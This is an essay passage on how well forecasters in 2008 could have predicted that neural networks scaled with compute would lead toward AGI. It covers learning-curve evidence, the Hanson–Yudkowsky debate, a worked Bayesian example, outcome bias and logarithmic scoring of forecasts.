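The driverless-car races organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, are harder to classify. In March 2004 no vehicle got further than 12 kilometres along a desert course of more than 200. In October 2005 five finished a similar course, led by Sebastian Thrun's car. Two years later the cars had to drive about 96 kilometres through mock city streets, obeying traffic rules among other vehicles. Six of the eleven finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won.

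Computers got perhaps twice as fast between the first two races, which cannot explain the jump in distance from 12 kilometres to 212. The teams had better sensors, had tested more, and handled uncertainty better. Thrun's car learned what a drivable surface looked like by comparing its camera pictures with nearby ground that its lasers had measured. The races were therefore evidence that learning and probability worked better than hand-written rules, and that patient engineering mattered more than faster chips or deep theory. They were weak evidence about AGI, since the engineers had designed each car for one job.

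### Fifty years without a general system

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, had hoped that ten people could make significant progress in one summer. More than fifty years later, no system had general intelligence, whether designed from a theory or otherwise. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had built a program they named the General Problem Solver, which solved logic exercises and puzzles. Neither Lenat's collection of common-sense knowledge nor Hutter's AIXI had led to a general system.

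This record is weaker evidence against principled AGI than it looks, because very few people had spent those decades trying to derive a whole mind from a theory. Most AI researchers had built programs for particular tasks. Neural networks were also about fifty years old, counting from Rosenblatt's Perceptron, and had not produced general intelligence either. But they had produced machines that read cheques, and they had kept getting better at recognising handwritten digits. A supporter of principled AGI could point to Pearl's work on probability as a useful step, but had no crude early version of the whole system and no way to tell whether the research was getting closer to one.

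The same fifty years gave reason to distrust anyone who predicted a date. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later examined the record more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used 257 predictions collected by researchers for the Singularity Institute, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were much like those whose dates were still to come.

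The compilation includes predictions from after 2008, but someone in 2008 could have found enough of the older ones to see the pattern. If people in the 1960s and the 1990s all thought AGI was about twenty years away, their dates probably had little to do with evidence. The pattern fits Legg, who chose 2025 around 1999, and roughly fits Kurzweil's 2029. Moravec had at least given a calculation that others could check, and Legg had not moved his date as it came closer. A sceptic could still reply that no dated forecast of human-level AI had ever come true.

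Most experts were far more cautious by then. In July 2006 the organisers of AI@50, an anniversary conference at Dartmouth, asked attendees when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41 percent said it would never happen. The question set a higher standard than AGI, and not all the attendees were AI researchers. Even so, the result was hard to reconcile with Legg's estimate of 2025. It was also discouraging if Yudkowsky's institute hoped to finish a theory soon, but it suggested there might be plenty of time to work on one.

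### The missing curve

Moravec had a curve for computing power, and Thompson had one that linked computing power to strength at chess. A believer in neural networks needed a similar curve showing their performance rising smoothly as compute grew by many orders of magnitude. Gwern, who says he is usually willing to believe trends on graphs, could not remember one and asked, "What graph should I have believed, or if it didn't exist, why not?"

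Several people had come close to asking what much more data would do. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) at AT&T Bell Laboratories described a way to predict how well a classifier would do when trained on a full database, without training it on all the data. They showed that it worked for networks with one layer and with several. Training on a large database took a lot of computer time, and they wanted to avoid wasting it on poor designs. They did not ask what would happen with a thousand times more data than anyone had.

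In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, Müller, Finke and colleagues used a supercomputer to test a theory of how error shrinks as examples accumulate. With many examples, error fell in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of examples, as the theory predicted. But the networks were small, and the curve greatly overstated how fast error falls on real problems. Ten times the data would cut the avoidable error to a tenth if it fell as 1/t, but only to about half if it fell as t^(−0.3), which is closer to what people later measured on some real tasks.

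The closest thing to the missing curve for a multilayer network came from speech recognition. Dan Ellis and Nelson Morgan, in Berkeley, trained networks to recognise the sounds in radio and television news, and varied both the size of the network and the amount of speech. Ellis (1998) reported runs with up to 8,000 hidden units and 142 hours of speech, the largest of which took 21 days. The share of words the system got wrong fell from 38.6 to 31.6 percent. The largest run needed about fifteen times as much arithmetic for each pass through the data as the group's routine experiments, which used 2,000 units and 37 hours of speech.

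Ellis and Morgan (1999), in *Size matters*, concluded that larger networks and more data helped when both grew together. For a fixed training time, they found that the best balance was about 25 training examples for each weight. They were surprised that such a simple system did so well. They also found diminishing returns for the largest systems. Returns can diminish while a method keeps improving, but a reader could easily have concluded that this one was near its limit. If every doubling removes a tenth of the errors, an error rate of 40 percent falls to 36, then 32.4, then 29.2, and continues to fall by smaller and smaller steps. To tell a curve of this kind from one that is levelling off, researchers need a much wider range than Ellis and Morgan had.

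One of the four programs Banko and Brill tested was a single-layer perceptron, and it kept improving as the training text grew a thousandfold. Training time grows at least in proportion to the text, so the result, public since 2001, arguably showed a neural network improving smoothly over three orders of magnitude of compute. But a single-layer network cannot learn features of its own, and the task was to choose between a few words, so extending the trend to general intelligence would have been bold.

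The evidence for deep networks came nine years too late for a forecaster in 2008. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) showed that error fell as a power of the amount of data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. A better network design lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. A review, *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), still called the power law only "a good candidate", because few researchers had tested it properly against other formulas.

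Gwern thinks the curve was missing because general methods look bad while computers are slow and data are scarce. Under those conditions, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program. Such programs tend to gain least from later growth in computing power and data, but nobody can see this yet. General methods therefore attract little money, and without it nobody can get the large-scale results that researchers would need to justify a huge experiment.

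The amount of computing needed to train language models supports this. Google had two trillion tokens of text in 2007, and Bengio's network needed three weeks on 40 processors to go through 14 million words five times. At that speed, a single pass through Google's text in three weeks would have taken more than a million processors, or a few hundred thousand of the faster ones available by 2008. Gwern goes further and argues that no change in ideas or funding could have brought deep learning forward by decades, but that is harder to accept for smaller experiments. Ellis and Morgan's largest run took three weeks in 1998. By the usual eighteen-month doubling, the same money would have bought about a hundred times as much computing ten years later, enough to extend their curve by two orders of magnitude, but apparently no laboratory did so.

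## How a careful forecaster should have weighed the views

A forecaster assigning probabilities in December 2008 had to decide how much fifty years of weak results counted against neural networks. On the compute-driven view, the networks were bound to disappoint because computers were far too slow, so their record was weak evidence of what they could do on faster machines. But people can excuse any failure by saying that conditions weren't right yet, and if they always do, no result could show that the idea is wrong.

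### What the weak results showed

A failure counts against an idea only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the idea were right. Suppose a new kind of network can work well, but only with one in fifty of its possible setups, which differ in such things as the number of layers or the size of the training steps. A laboratory that tries five setups has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent, of finding one that works. It would therefore fail about 90 percent of the time if the idea were right and every time if it were wrong, so its failure should hardly change anyone's mind. With 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 98 percent, and a complete failure would be almost sixty times as likely if the idea were wrong as if it were right.

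Laboratories with slow computers could usually test an idea only a few times. Gwern Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), said that researchers in this position would typically see the idea fail, give up and do something else. One example is the residual network, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Researchers published the idea in 1988, and it worked, but on networks too small to be useful. Others reinvented it in 2015, and it became one of the most important designs in deep learning.

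Gwern has also asked whether the doubters were wrong for good reasons, like the ancient Greeks who rejected the sun-centred system that Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC. If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, but nobody could see a shift. The stars do shift, but even the nearest moves by only about 1.5 seconds of arc, and the naked eye can't make out much less than 60. The Greeks reasoned well from what they could see, but they wrongly assumed the stars were close enough for the shift to be visible.

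People who doubted neural networks in 2008 had less excuse, because Moravec had published an estimate of how far computers fell short of the brain. He thought AI programs in 1998 needed 200,000 times more computing power to match it. If the power available to them doubled every eighteen months, they still needed about 2,000 times more in 2008. Even if Moravec had overestimated the brain's computing power a hundredfold, ordinary research computers would have been 2,000 times too slow in 1998 and twenty times too slow in 2008.

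A network with a two-thousandth of the brain's power shouldn't be able to hold a conversation, but if the approach was right, it should have been good at something. Neural networks read digits and cheques very well, but they did worse than support vector machines at recognising objects in photographs, a kind of task they were supposed to suit. That result deserved more weight than the absence of AGI, but it was still fairly weak evidence against the approach because the test collection had only about fifty pictures of most objects.

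Slow computers would also eventually stop being a good excuse for poor results from neural networks. Moravec expected machines with the power of a brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Suppose a forecaster gave neural networks a 40 percent chance of leading to AGI, and thought that if they were the right approach, there was only a one in ten chance that they would still perform poorly on such machines in 2030. If they did perform poorly, the forecaster would have had to lower the 40 percent to about 6 percent. The excuse still held in 2008, even though the fastest supercomputer had already passed Moravec's figure for the brain, because nobody had used a machine like that to train a large neural network.

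### The trap

Gwern describes an "epistemic trap" that helps explain why so few people worked on general methods. These methods look bad on slow computers with little data, which discourages people from working on them and keeps their results poor. As failures accumulate, people stop paying attention to forecasts based on falling hardware prices, even though a serious attempt gets cheaper every year.

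More money for a few big projects might not have solved this. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced demonstrations on supercomputers years earlier that were impressive enough to justify the expense. But to find those techniques, they needed to run many failed prototypes on supercomputers, and nobody would pay for that. Progress had to wait until a single graphics card was powerful enough for researchers to test and discard prototypes cheaply. By then the hardware was so far ahead of its use in AI that results improved very suddenly. Gwern thinks that if researchers had known the right techniques from the start, results would have improved gradually from the 1980s.

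Gwern considers the trap unavoidable, arguing that if Marvin Minsky had not pointed out the Perceptron's limits, someone else would have, and that if researchers had invented backpropagation in the 1950s, they would have had hardly anything to use it on. *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* similarly holds that computing infrastructure and software limited the field for decades, and gives much of the credit for AlexNet's leap to the engineers who built that infrastructure and software. These arguments are more persuasive about large systems than about modest experiments like Ellis and Morgan's.

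Gwern said in the interview that researchers write up their discoveries as nice-sounding stories and leave out much of the trial and error. Even researchers who knew how much luck and computing power their own results had taken assumed that other laboratories worked by deep insight. If so, an outsider in 2008 who studied the literature carefully would also have overestimated how much insight mattered.

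The problem with the trap argument is that supporters of almost any failed method can use it. By 2008, Douglas Lenat's common-sense database, Cyc, had been under construction for 23 years and contained millions of facts. Robin Hanson's "Economics of the Singularity," published in *IEEE Spectrum* that June, raised the possibility that Cyc would eventually know enough to start reading for itself and would then learn faster and faster. Cyc's supporters could have said that it was bound to look useless until then. Someone working on principled AGI could say the same about a theory with one missing part.

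A forecaster could tell a good method from a bad one by checking whether results improved when the method got more of what it supposedly lacked. Neural networks did quite well on this test, recognising speech better when researchers gave them more units and more recordings. Cyc, by contrast, had grown to millions of facts without learning to read. Principled AGI is harder to test this way because nobody can measure how much of a theory is still missing.

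### Hanson's other candidates

Hanson favored copying a brain over using neural networks or looking for a theory. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, he guessed that copying a brain without trying to understand the mind was the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century. He found it interesting to argue that AGI would follow once computers matched the brain, or to hope that Cyc would take off or a "new Einstein" would discover a general theory of intelligence, but he thought these approaches were unlikely to succeed soon.

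Someone would scan a human brain in enough detail to record the type and position of every part of every neuron. Researchers would work out how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer would run the model. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, the computer would behave like the person whose brain it was. Hanson expected computers and scanners to be good enough within a few decades, though he thought the models of neuron parts might take longer. As a sign of progress, he mentioned a Stockholm team's 2004 simulation of 8 million neurons. The human brain has more than 10,000 times as many, and simulating neurons in general is easier than copying a particular brain.

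In November 2008, in posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson estimated that brain emulation was two to six decades away. He accepted the view of most older AI researchers that programmers were many decades from writing an AGI by hand, so he expected emulation to come first. He listed emulation and hand-coding as feasible approaches and believed Yudkowsky agreed. He didn't list training a general system on a very large computer, but he didn't say his list was complete.

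Hanson also found Lenat's reasons for building Cyc plausible. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program EURISKO that AI programs learn slowly because they contain so little knowledge, and that researchers worried too much about how to design them. Hanson thought a program that could use Cyc would be feasible well before one that could learn from ordinary writing.

Another of Hanson's arguments counted against principled AGI more directly. Douglas Engelbart understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had so many of the right insights so early, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped much, because good tools also need thousands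 of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AGI also needs many such improvements, a small group with a good theory is unlikely to build it first. One case can't establish that AGI does, but a forecaster could have considered the argument in 2008, and it fits how deep learning developed.

### Forecasting from past trends

Hanson based much of his forecasting on what psychologists call the outside view, in which you judge a project by how similar past projects went. In an inside view, you think through the details of the project itself. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson argued that people rely too much on the inside view and forget how quickly errors add up. If a story about the future has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of being right, the whole story has only about a 35 percent chance of being right.

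He applied this to economic history. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. After farming began, it doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Each change made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. Hanson thought another such change might be near, after which the economy would double every week to every month. Speeding up a 15-year doubling time by the same factors gives about three weeks to three months, so his figures don't support the lower part of his range. He expected intelligent machines to cause the change because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Only something that replaced or greatly improved human labour could therefore have such a large effect.

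Yudkowsky (2005) had already rejected this kind of forecasting in a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He wrote that no past situation was similar enough to say when AI would arrive, and that anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed". Hanson (2005) replied that useful comparisons don't need such close similarity. He suggested looking at other cases in which someone had predicted an event and called it unprecedented.

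Yudkowsky replied more fully on 18 November 2008. He accepted that the outside view works better for familiar kinds of project, where people tend to be too optimistic. But he thought a trend is only as reliable as whatever produces it. Human engineers produced Moore's Law, so nobody should expect it to continue unchanged once machines that think a million times faster are designing the chips. For really new things, he thought people could at best work out the causes and draw loose conclusions, such as "Things should speed up here". He asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the pattern of growth stopped. Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half, so he wasn't treating the pattern as a law.

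The argument is a good objection to extending Moore's Law far into a future with superhuman engineers, but Moravec's and Legg's forecasts only required human engineers to keep making faster chips into the 2020s. Yudkowsky wrote in the same post that he wouldn't bet against someone who extended Moore's Law to 2015. By his own standard, the hardware forecasts were fairly sound, and his dispute with Moravec was about how much hardware a mind needs.

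When he was younger, he had agreed with Moravec about that too, and used to talk about Moore's Law and the date when computers would match the brain. He later realised that the hardware requirement depends on how well the designers understand intelligence, felt "betrayed", and decided that the whole approach was silly. He also admitted that he had worked out his reasons for avoiding numerical forecasts partly after he stopped making them. Rejecting the whole approach looks like an overreaction, because Moravec's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still be a good reason to expect more from AI in the 2020s than in the 1980s.

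Yudkowsky had a stronger point about the choice of comparison. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the past cases that give the answer it wants. One critic had grouped belief in the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly never come true, while Hanson had grouped the singularity itself with the rise of farming and industry. The same problem arises in forecasting how people will build AGI. Those who favour trial and error can cite steam engines, which engineers built well before anyone had a good theory of heat. Those who favour theory can cite the atomic bomb, which was built after physicists understood nuclear fission. Inventions of both kinds are common, so history gives forecasters no good reason to start with a probability near zero or near one for either approach.

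### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. The question is how people will build the first AGI, and there are three possible answers. "Principled AGI" keeps its usual meaning. "Learning with compute" means general learning methods, especially neural networks, trained on much faster machines with much more data. This is narrower than the compute-driven view, which Moravec held even though he expected engineers to program many of the parts. "Anything else" covers brain emulation, accumulated knowledge, mixtures of methods and the possibility that nobody ever builds AGI.

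The prior probabilities at the top of the table represent what someone believed before considering the evidence. The likelihoods below them show how probable each piece of evidence is under each answer. Only the ratios within a row matter, so each row is scaled to make its largest likelihood 1.

| | Principled AGI | Learning with compute | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 45% | 25% | 30% |
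| Weak results from neural networks | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gains from scale in chess, speech and translation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Failure of projects that started from a theory | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.135 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| Resulting probability | 26% | 39% | 35% |

For principled AGI, the product is 0.45 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.135. The three products add up to 0.515, and dividing each by this sum gives the last row.

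The figure of 0.8 reflects the judgment that slow computers explain most, but not all, of the disappointing results. The gains from scale are what you would expect if learning with compute is the answer, but they could easily have happened anyway, since a method can improve at chess without leading to general intelligence. The other likelihoods in that row are therefore not very low. The last likelihood for principled AGI is as high as 0.6 because few people had tried to build a whole mind from a theory.

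The prior of 45 percent for principled AGI was not out of line with opinion among people who worked on AGI, though it may look generous today. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported a survey of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in March 2009. No specific technical approach had strong support from more than a few of them, but probability theory had the most. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers. Most expected little benefit from an extra $100 billion a year, and according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), imagining such funding moved their predicted dates by only a few years. That money would have bought an enormous amount of computing, so most of them evidently did not think a lack of computing was holding AGI back.

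The survey doesn't support a much higher prior, though. It was small, and its participants had chosen to attend a conference on AGI. They also strongly agreed that combining many approaches was better than relying on one, which supports "anything else". And a theoretical breakthrough might have turned out to be a better way to train networks.

### How much the inputs matter

Changing a few of the numbers gives quite different results:

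| Change to the example | Principled AGI | Learning with compute | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 39% | 35% |
| Weak network results: 0.3 in place of 0.8 | 35% | 19% | 46% |
| Priors of 70%, 10% and 20% | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| Both of these changes | 58% | 8% | 33% |

Someone who uses 0.3 thinks neural networks should have achieved much more by 2008 if they were going to lead to AGI. This judgment halves the probability of learning with compute. Two people could agree about everything else, including what chess and speech recognition showed, and still reach very different probabilities. Someone who began with much more faith in theory would reach about the same 20 percent while accepting that slow computers explain most of the failures.

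The example has two serious weaknesses. Anyone who writes such a list now is likely to pick evidence that favors the view that turned out to be right. The list also omits evidence that Yudkowsky would probably have added, such as the success of Pearl's work on probability, where a clear theory replaced years of patches. If that evidence gets likelihoods of 1, 0.7 and 0.8, the results become 32, 33 and 34 percent, and the lead of learning with compute over principled AGI almost disappears.

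The pieces of evidence are also not independent. Programs for chess, speech and translation all improved partly because the same chips got faster, so together they are much weaker evidence than three separate discoveries, and the table treats them as one item. Giving each its own row with the same likelihoods would raise the probability of learning with compute from 39 to 67 percent without any new information.

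### What someone could reasonably have believed

A careful forecaster in December 2008 could have defended any probability between about 10 and 50 percent for learning with compute, and roughly the same range for principled AGI, though the exact limits are a matter of judgment. For principled AGI, a probability near the top of that range required a strong prior belief in theory. They also had to leave a substantial probability for everything else, because Hanson's case for brain emulation was respectable and nobody had ruled out that AGI would need several methods together.

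A probability of one in a thousand for learning with compute was not defensible. To get there from 10 percent, which was already sceptical, a forecaster would have needed evidence about 110 times as probable if the approach was wrong as if it was right. Even on the harsher reading, the weak results were only about three times as probable if it was wrong, and the gains from scale were evidence in its favour. A lower starting point would have been hard to justify, because the only known general intelligence, the human brain, is itself a network that learns. Artificial networks imitated the brain only crudely, which justified doubt but not near certainty that they would fail.

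A forecast of 90 percent was equally hard to justify. Nobody in 2008 had a curve showing deep networks improving over many orders of magnitude, or knew what design or data a general system would need. Gwern was much better informed in 2020 and still unsure. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written that year, Gwern admits having thought that the gains from larger language models were already slowing and that, by 100 billion weights, further growth might be hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and the gains had not slowed.

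## Forecasting error or bad luck

A forecaster in 2008 could have defended giving neural networks on fast computers anything from a 10 to a 50 percent chance of leading to AGI. Now that the most capable AI systems use such networks, the higher estimates look much better than the lower ones, partly because people often make the mistake of judging decisions by their outcomes.

### Judging a decision by its result

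Psychologists call the mistake outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) measured it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by asking 20 students to rate the thinking behind a list of medical decisions, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would end the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His doctor chose to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

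Each student saw both versions, far apart in the list, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which should have hidden some of the bias. Near the end of the study, the researchers asked eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven had shown the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person read only one version, and the effect was considerably larger.

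Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to Yudkowsky's situation. Forty people rated a man's decision to take $200 instead of an 80 percent chance of $300, determined by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from 30 to −30, they gave his decision an average of 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. Yudkowsky similarly passed over neural networks, and readers of his old posts know that neural networks later succeeded.

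Knowing the result also distorts people's sense of the odds. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who had been told an outcome overestimated how likely it would have seemed to people who hadn't.

Baron and Hershey thought outcomes were sometimes relevant. Drawing a red card from a pack teaches you something about the pack only if you don't already know which cards it contains. The success of deep learning is like a card from an unknown pack, so it should change what people believe about building AI. An outcome can also be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, but it is a poor clue here because Yudkowsky published his reasons at length and anyone can examine them directly.

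### Scoring a probability

A forecast is easier to judge fairly if it comes with a probability. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Nobody can check calibration with one event, but forecasters can still score a single forecast with the logarithmic score, a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. *Scoring Rules*, on the Alignment Forum, gives "surprisal" as another name for it.

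Suppose the first AGI does come from today's line of neural networks, which is likely but not yet certain. Three imaginary forecasters gave this route different probabilities in 2008:

| Forecaster | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 0.92 |
| Bruno | 20% | 1.61 |
| Clara | 5% | 3.00 |

The outcome was twice as probable on Anna's view as on Bruno's. If you had considered them equally good judges, you should now favour Anna by only 2 to 1, which barely separates them. Favouring one of them by 20 to 1 would take about thirty independent questions on which Anna said 40 percent and Bruno 20. The ratio between Anna and Clara is 8 to 1, which is worth noticing, but even if Clara were perfectly calibrated, events she gave a 5 percent chance would happen one time in twenty.

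The penalty also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If Bruno believes 20 percent and reports it, his expected penalty is 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.8 × 0.22, or about 0.50. If he says 5 percent to sound tougher, it rises to 0.2 × 3.00 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 0.64. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "strictly proper" if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Developers train language models with the same penalty, for much the same reason.

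Forecasting sites use different proper scoring rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Metaculus uses logarithmic scores and Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score. In its simplest form, the Brier score for an event that happened is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave it. Clara's forecast of 5 percent would get a penalty of 0.90, and a forecast of one in a thousand would get 0.998, which is hardly any higher. Their logarithmic penalties are 3.0 and 6.9. The logarithmic score is more useful here because it matters a great deal whether someone in 2008 thought neural networks were unlikely to succeed or practically certain to fail.

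Nobody can calculate Yudkowsky's penalty, because he never gave a probability. It would be 1.61 if he privately put the probability at 20 percent, and 6.91 if he put it at one in a thousand. If you took literally his remark that an idea won't work until you know it will, the probability would be zero and the penalty infinite, but a slogan shouldn't be scored as a forecast. Moravec's 1998 paper has the same gap, since it gives dates for the hardware but no probability that minds would follow.

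### Whether AI could have gone another way

Losing this bet may not have been bad luck in the way that losing at roulette is, because it is not clear that AI could have developed differently after 2008. Companies were making graphics cards for gamers, so researchers were going to get them whatever anyone thought of neural networks. Once a card costing a few hundred dollars could train a large network, somebody was likely to try it, and more than one group did. Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland won image-recognition contests in 2011 with networks trained on graphics cards, a year before AlexNet.

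Without one of the lucky events, deep learning would more likely have succeeded later than lost to a rival approach. Suppose nobody had wanted video games, and researchers had to use ordinary processors with a fiftieth of the speed of graphics processors. If processors doubled in speed every two years, they would have needed about eleven years to catch up, and something like AlexNet would have appeared around 2023. No theory of intelligence or brain emulation was close to producing AGI by then. But those approaches might have done better in such a world, since deep learning would have drawn away less talent and money.

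The success of deep learning was probably close to settled by 2008, but forecasters could still reasonably be uncertain about it, just as someone should give 50 percent odds of heads for a coin that has already landed under a cup. Gwern asked whether people had been wrong or just unlucky. If the outcome was already settled, "unlucky" could only mean that the evidence they had was misleading.

A forecaster, unlike a gambler, can sometimes get more information before betting. Yudkowsky could have read more of the work on speech and language, where bigger networks and more text kept helping. But his institute had neither the computers nor the staff to train large networks, and the laboratories that had both didn't run the decisive experiment either. Because the missing information would have been expensive to get, he could reasonably have given large networks a low probability of success, but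 not a tiny one.

Yudkowsky underestimated how much computing power AGI projects would use, how capable opaque networks would become and how much money companies would spend. These should count as closer to one mistake than three, because anyone who got one hidden fact wrong, that networks keep improving as they grow, was bound to be wrong about several things at once.

### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

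Several forecasts are better evidence of a forecaster's judgment than one, provided they don't all depend on the same fact. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, examined some of Yudkowsky's other forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought many people were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had repeatedly made dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

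The oldest example is about nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010" and would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. Garfinkel's next example bears directly on principled AGI. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to create an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute was designing a programming language for this AI called Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems that no other language realistically could. By 2005 Yudkowsky was telling would-be programmers that he had a considerably deeper theory than the one in his 2002 paper, and that it might allow a few brilliant people to build the AI.

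These statements are better evidence of overconfidence than anything Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks in 2008, because they give dates and show how close he thought his own theory was to a working system. But they are old, and he later disowned everything he had written before 2003. By the time he debated Hanson, he had become much more careful about dates and was saying that neither of them knew even the decade in which AI would arrive. Garfinkel complained that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early errors, he mostly discussed how he had overlooked the difficulty of making AI safe, rather than why his forecasts had been so confident.

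Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. One of them is also weaker than he made it sound. He wrote that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. In the passage Garfinkel quoted in a footnote, Hanson raises this figure, and Yudkowsky replies that it doesn't sound right except perhaps for the very end of a process lasting years. Garfinkel later accepted that he had not done enough to support his main claim, about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, but he still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias towards drama and overconfidence.

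The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that people who never say anything bold don't accumulate failed predictions. He argued that Yudkowsky had been early and right in taking the dangers of AI seriously, and that for someone breaking new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and keep listening. Garfinkel answered that whether someone is an original thinker is a different question from whether to trust his probabilities. Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the 2008 forecast, because originality doesn't make a probability more accurate. But Ngo's point is a good reason not to rank Yudkowsky below people who made no predictions.

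### Who came off better, Yudkowsky or Hanson

In 2023 a LessWrong writer searched the collected edition of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate for predictions that later events had tested. Using one document made it harder to pick only the good predictions or only the bad ones. The writer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened, which is roughly the logarithmic score without the numbers.

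| Question | Whose view held up better |
|---|---|
| Is Lenat's Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who thought it hopeless |
| Will AI arrive before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky, by a little, since both men were very unsure |
| Will AI designs converge, so that one project can use another's results? | Hanson, who expected it |
| Does AI progress depend on large amounts of computing power? | Hanson, who stressed hardware more |
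| Will AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Unclear |
| Will AI come from a few big insights or many small ones? | Unclear |

The writer gave Hanson a slight edge, mainly because of computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a 2008 desktop computer, or possibly even a 1996 one, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. He was describing what was possible with a good enough design, so the success of huge networks doesn't refute him. But nobody who relied on his estimate would have expected the spending of the 2020s.

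Hanson's edge shrinks if we judge each man by what he believed in 2008. His most prescient line is that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously". But the same passage cites Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, so he wrote it more than two years after the original debate. In 2008 he was backing brain emulation and Cyc.

Some readers disagreed with the verdict. One thought Yudkowsky had been right about sharing, because companies mostly train each new system from scratch. Another asked whether modern chips or the transformer paper would help more if sent back to 2008, and favoured the paper. Rough arithmetic suggests that both ideas and hardware mattered. GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train. Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, did about 10¹⁵ a second, so at full efficiency it could have trained GPT-2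 in a little over three weeks, but GPT-3 would have taken it ten years. With the right ideas, researchers could have had a striking demonstration by 2009, but they would have needed faster machines to get much further.

In an exchange with Paul Christiano in late 2021, Yudkowsky claimed that later events had fit his views better than Hanson's. His favourite evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. He took this to show that an AI could do without the knowledge people had built up over centuries. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for quick progress in narrow tools. Language models are a stronger, more recent example for Hanson's side, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

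Yudkowsky also recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without having a part of the brain for car design, and he cited GPT-3's wide range of abilities as support. The LessWrong writer searched the collected debate for the passage and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky did say similar things there about general ability, but his recollection is weaker evidence than a written forecast would be.

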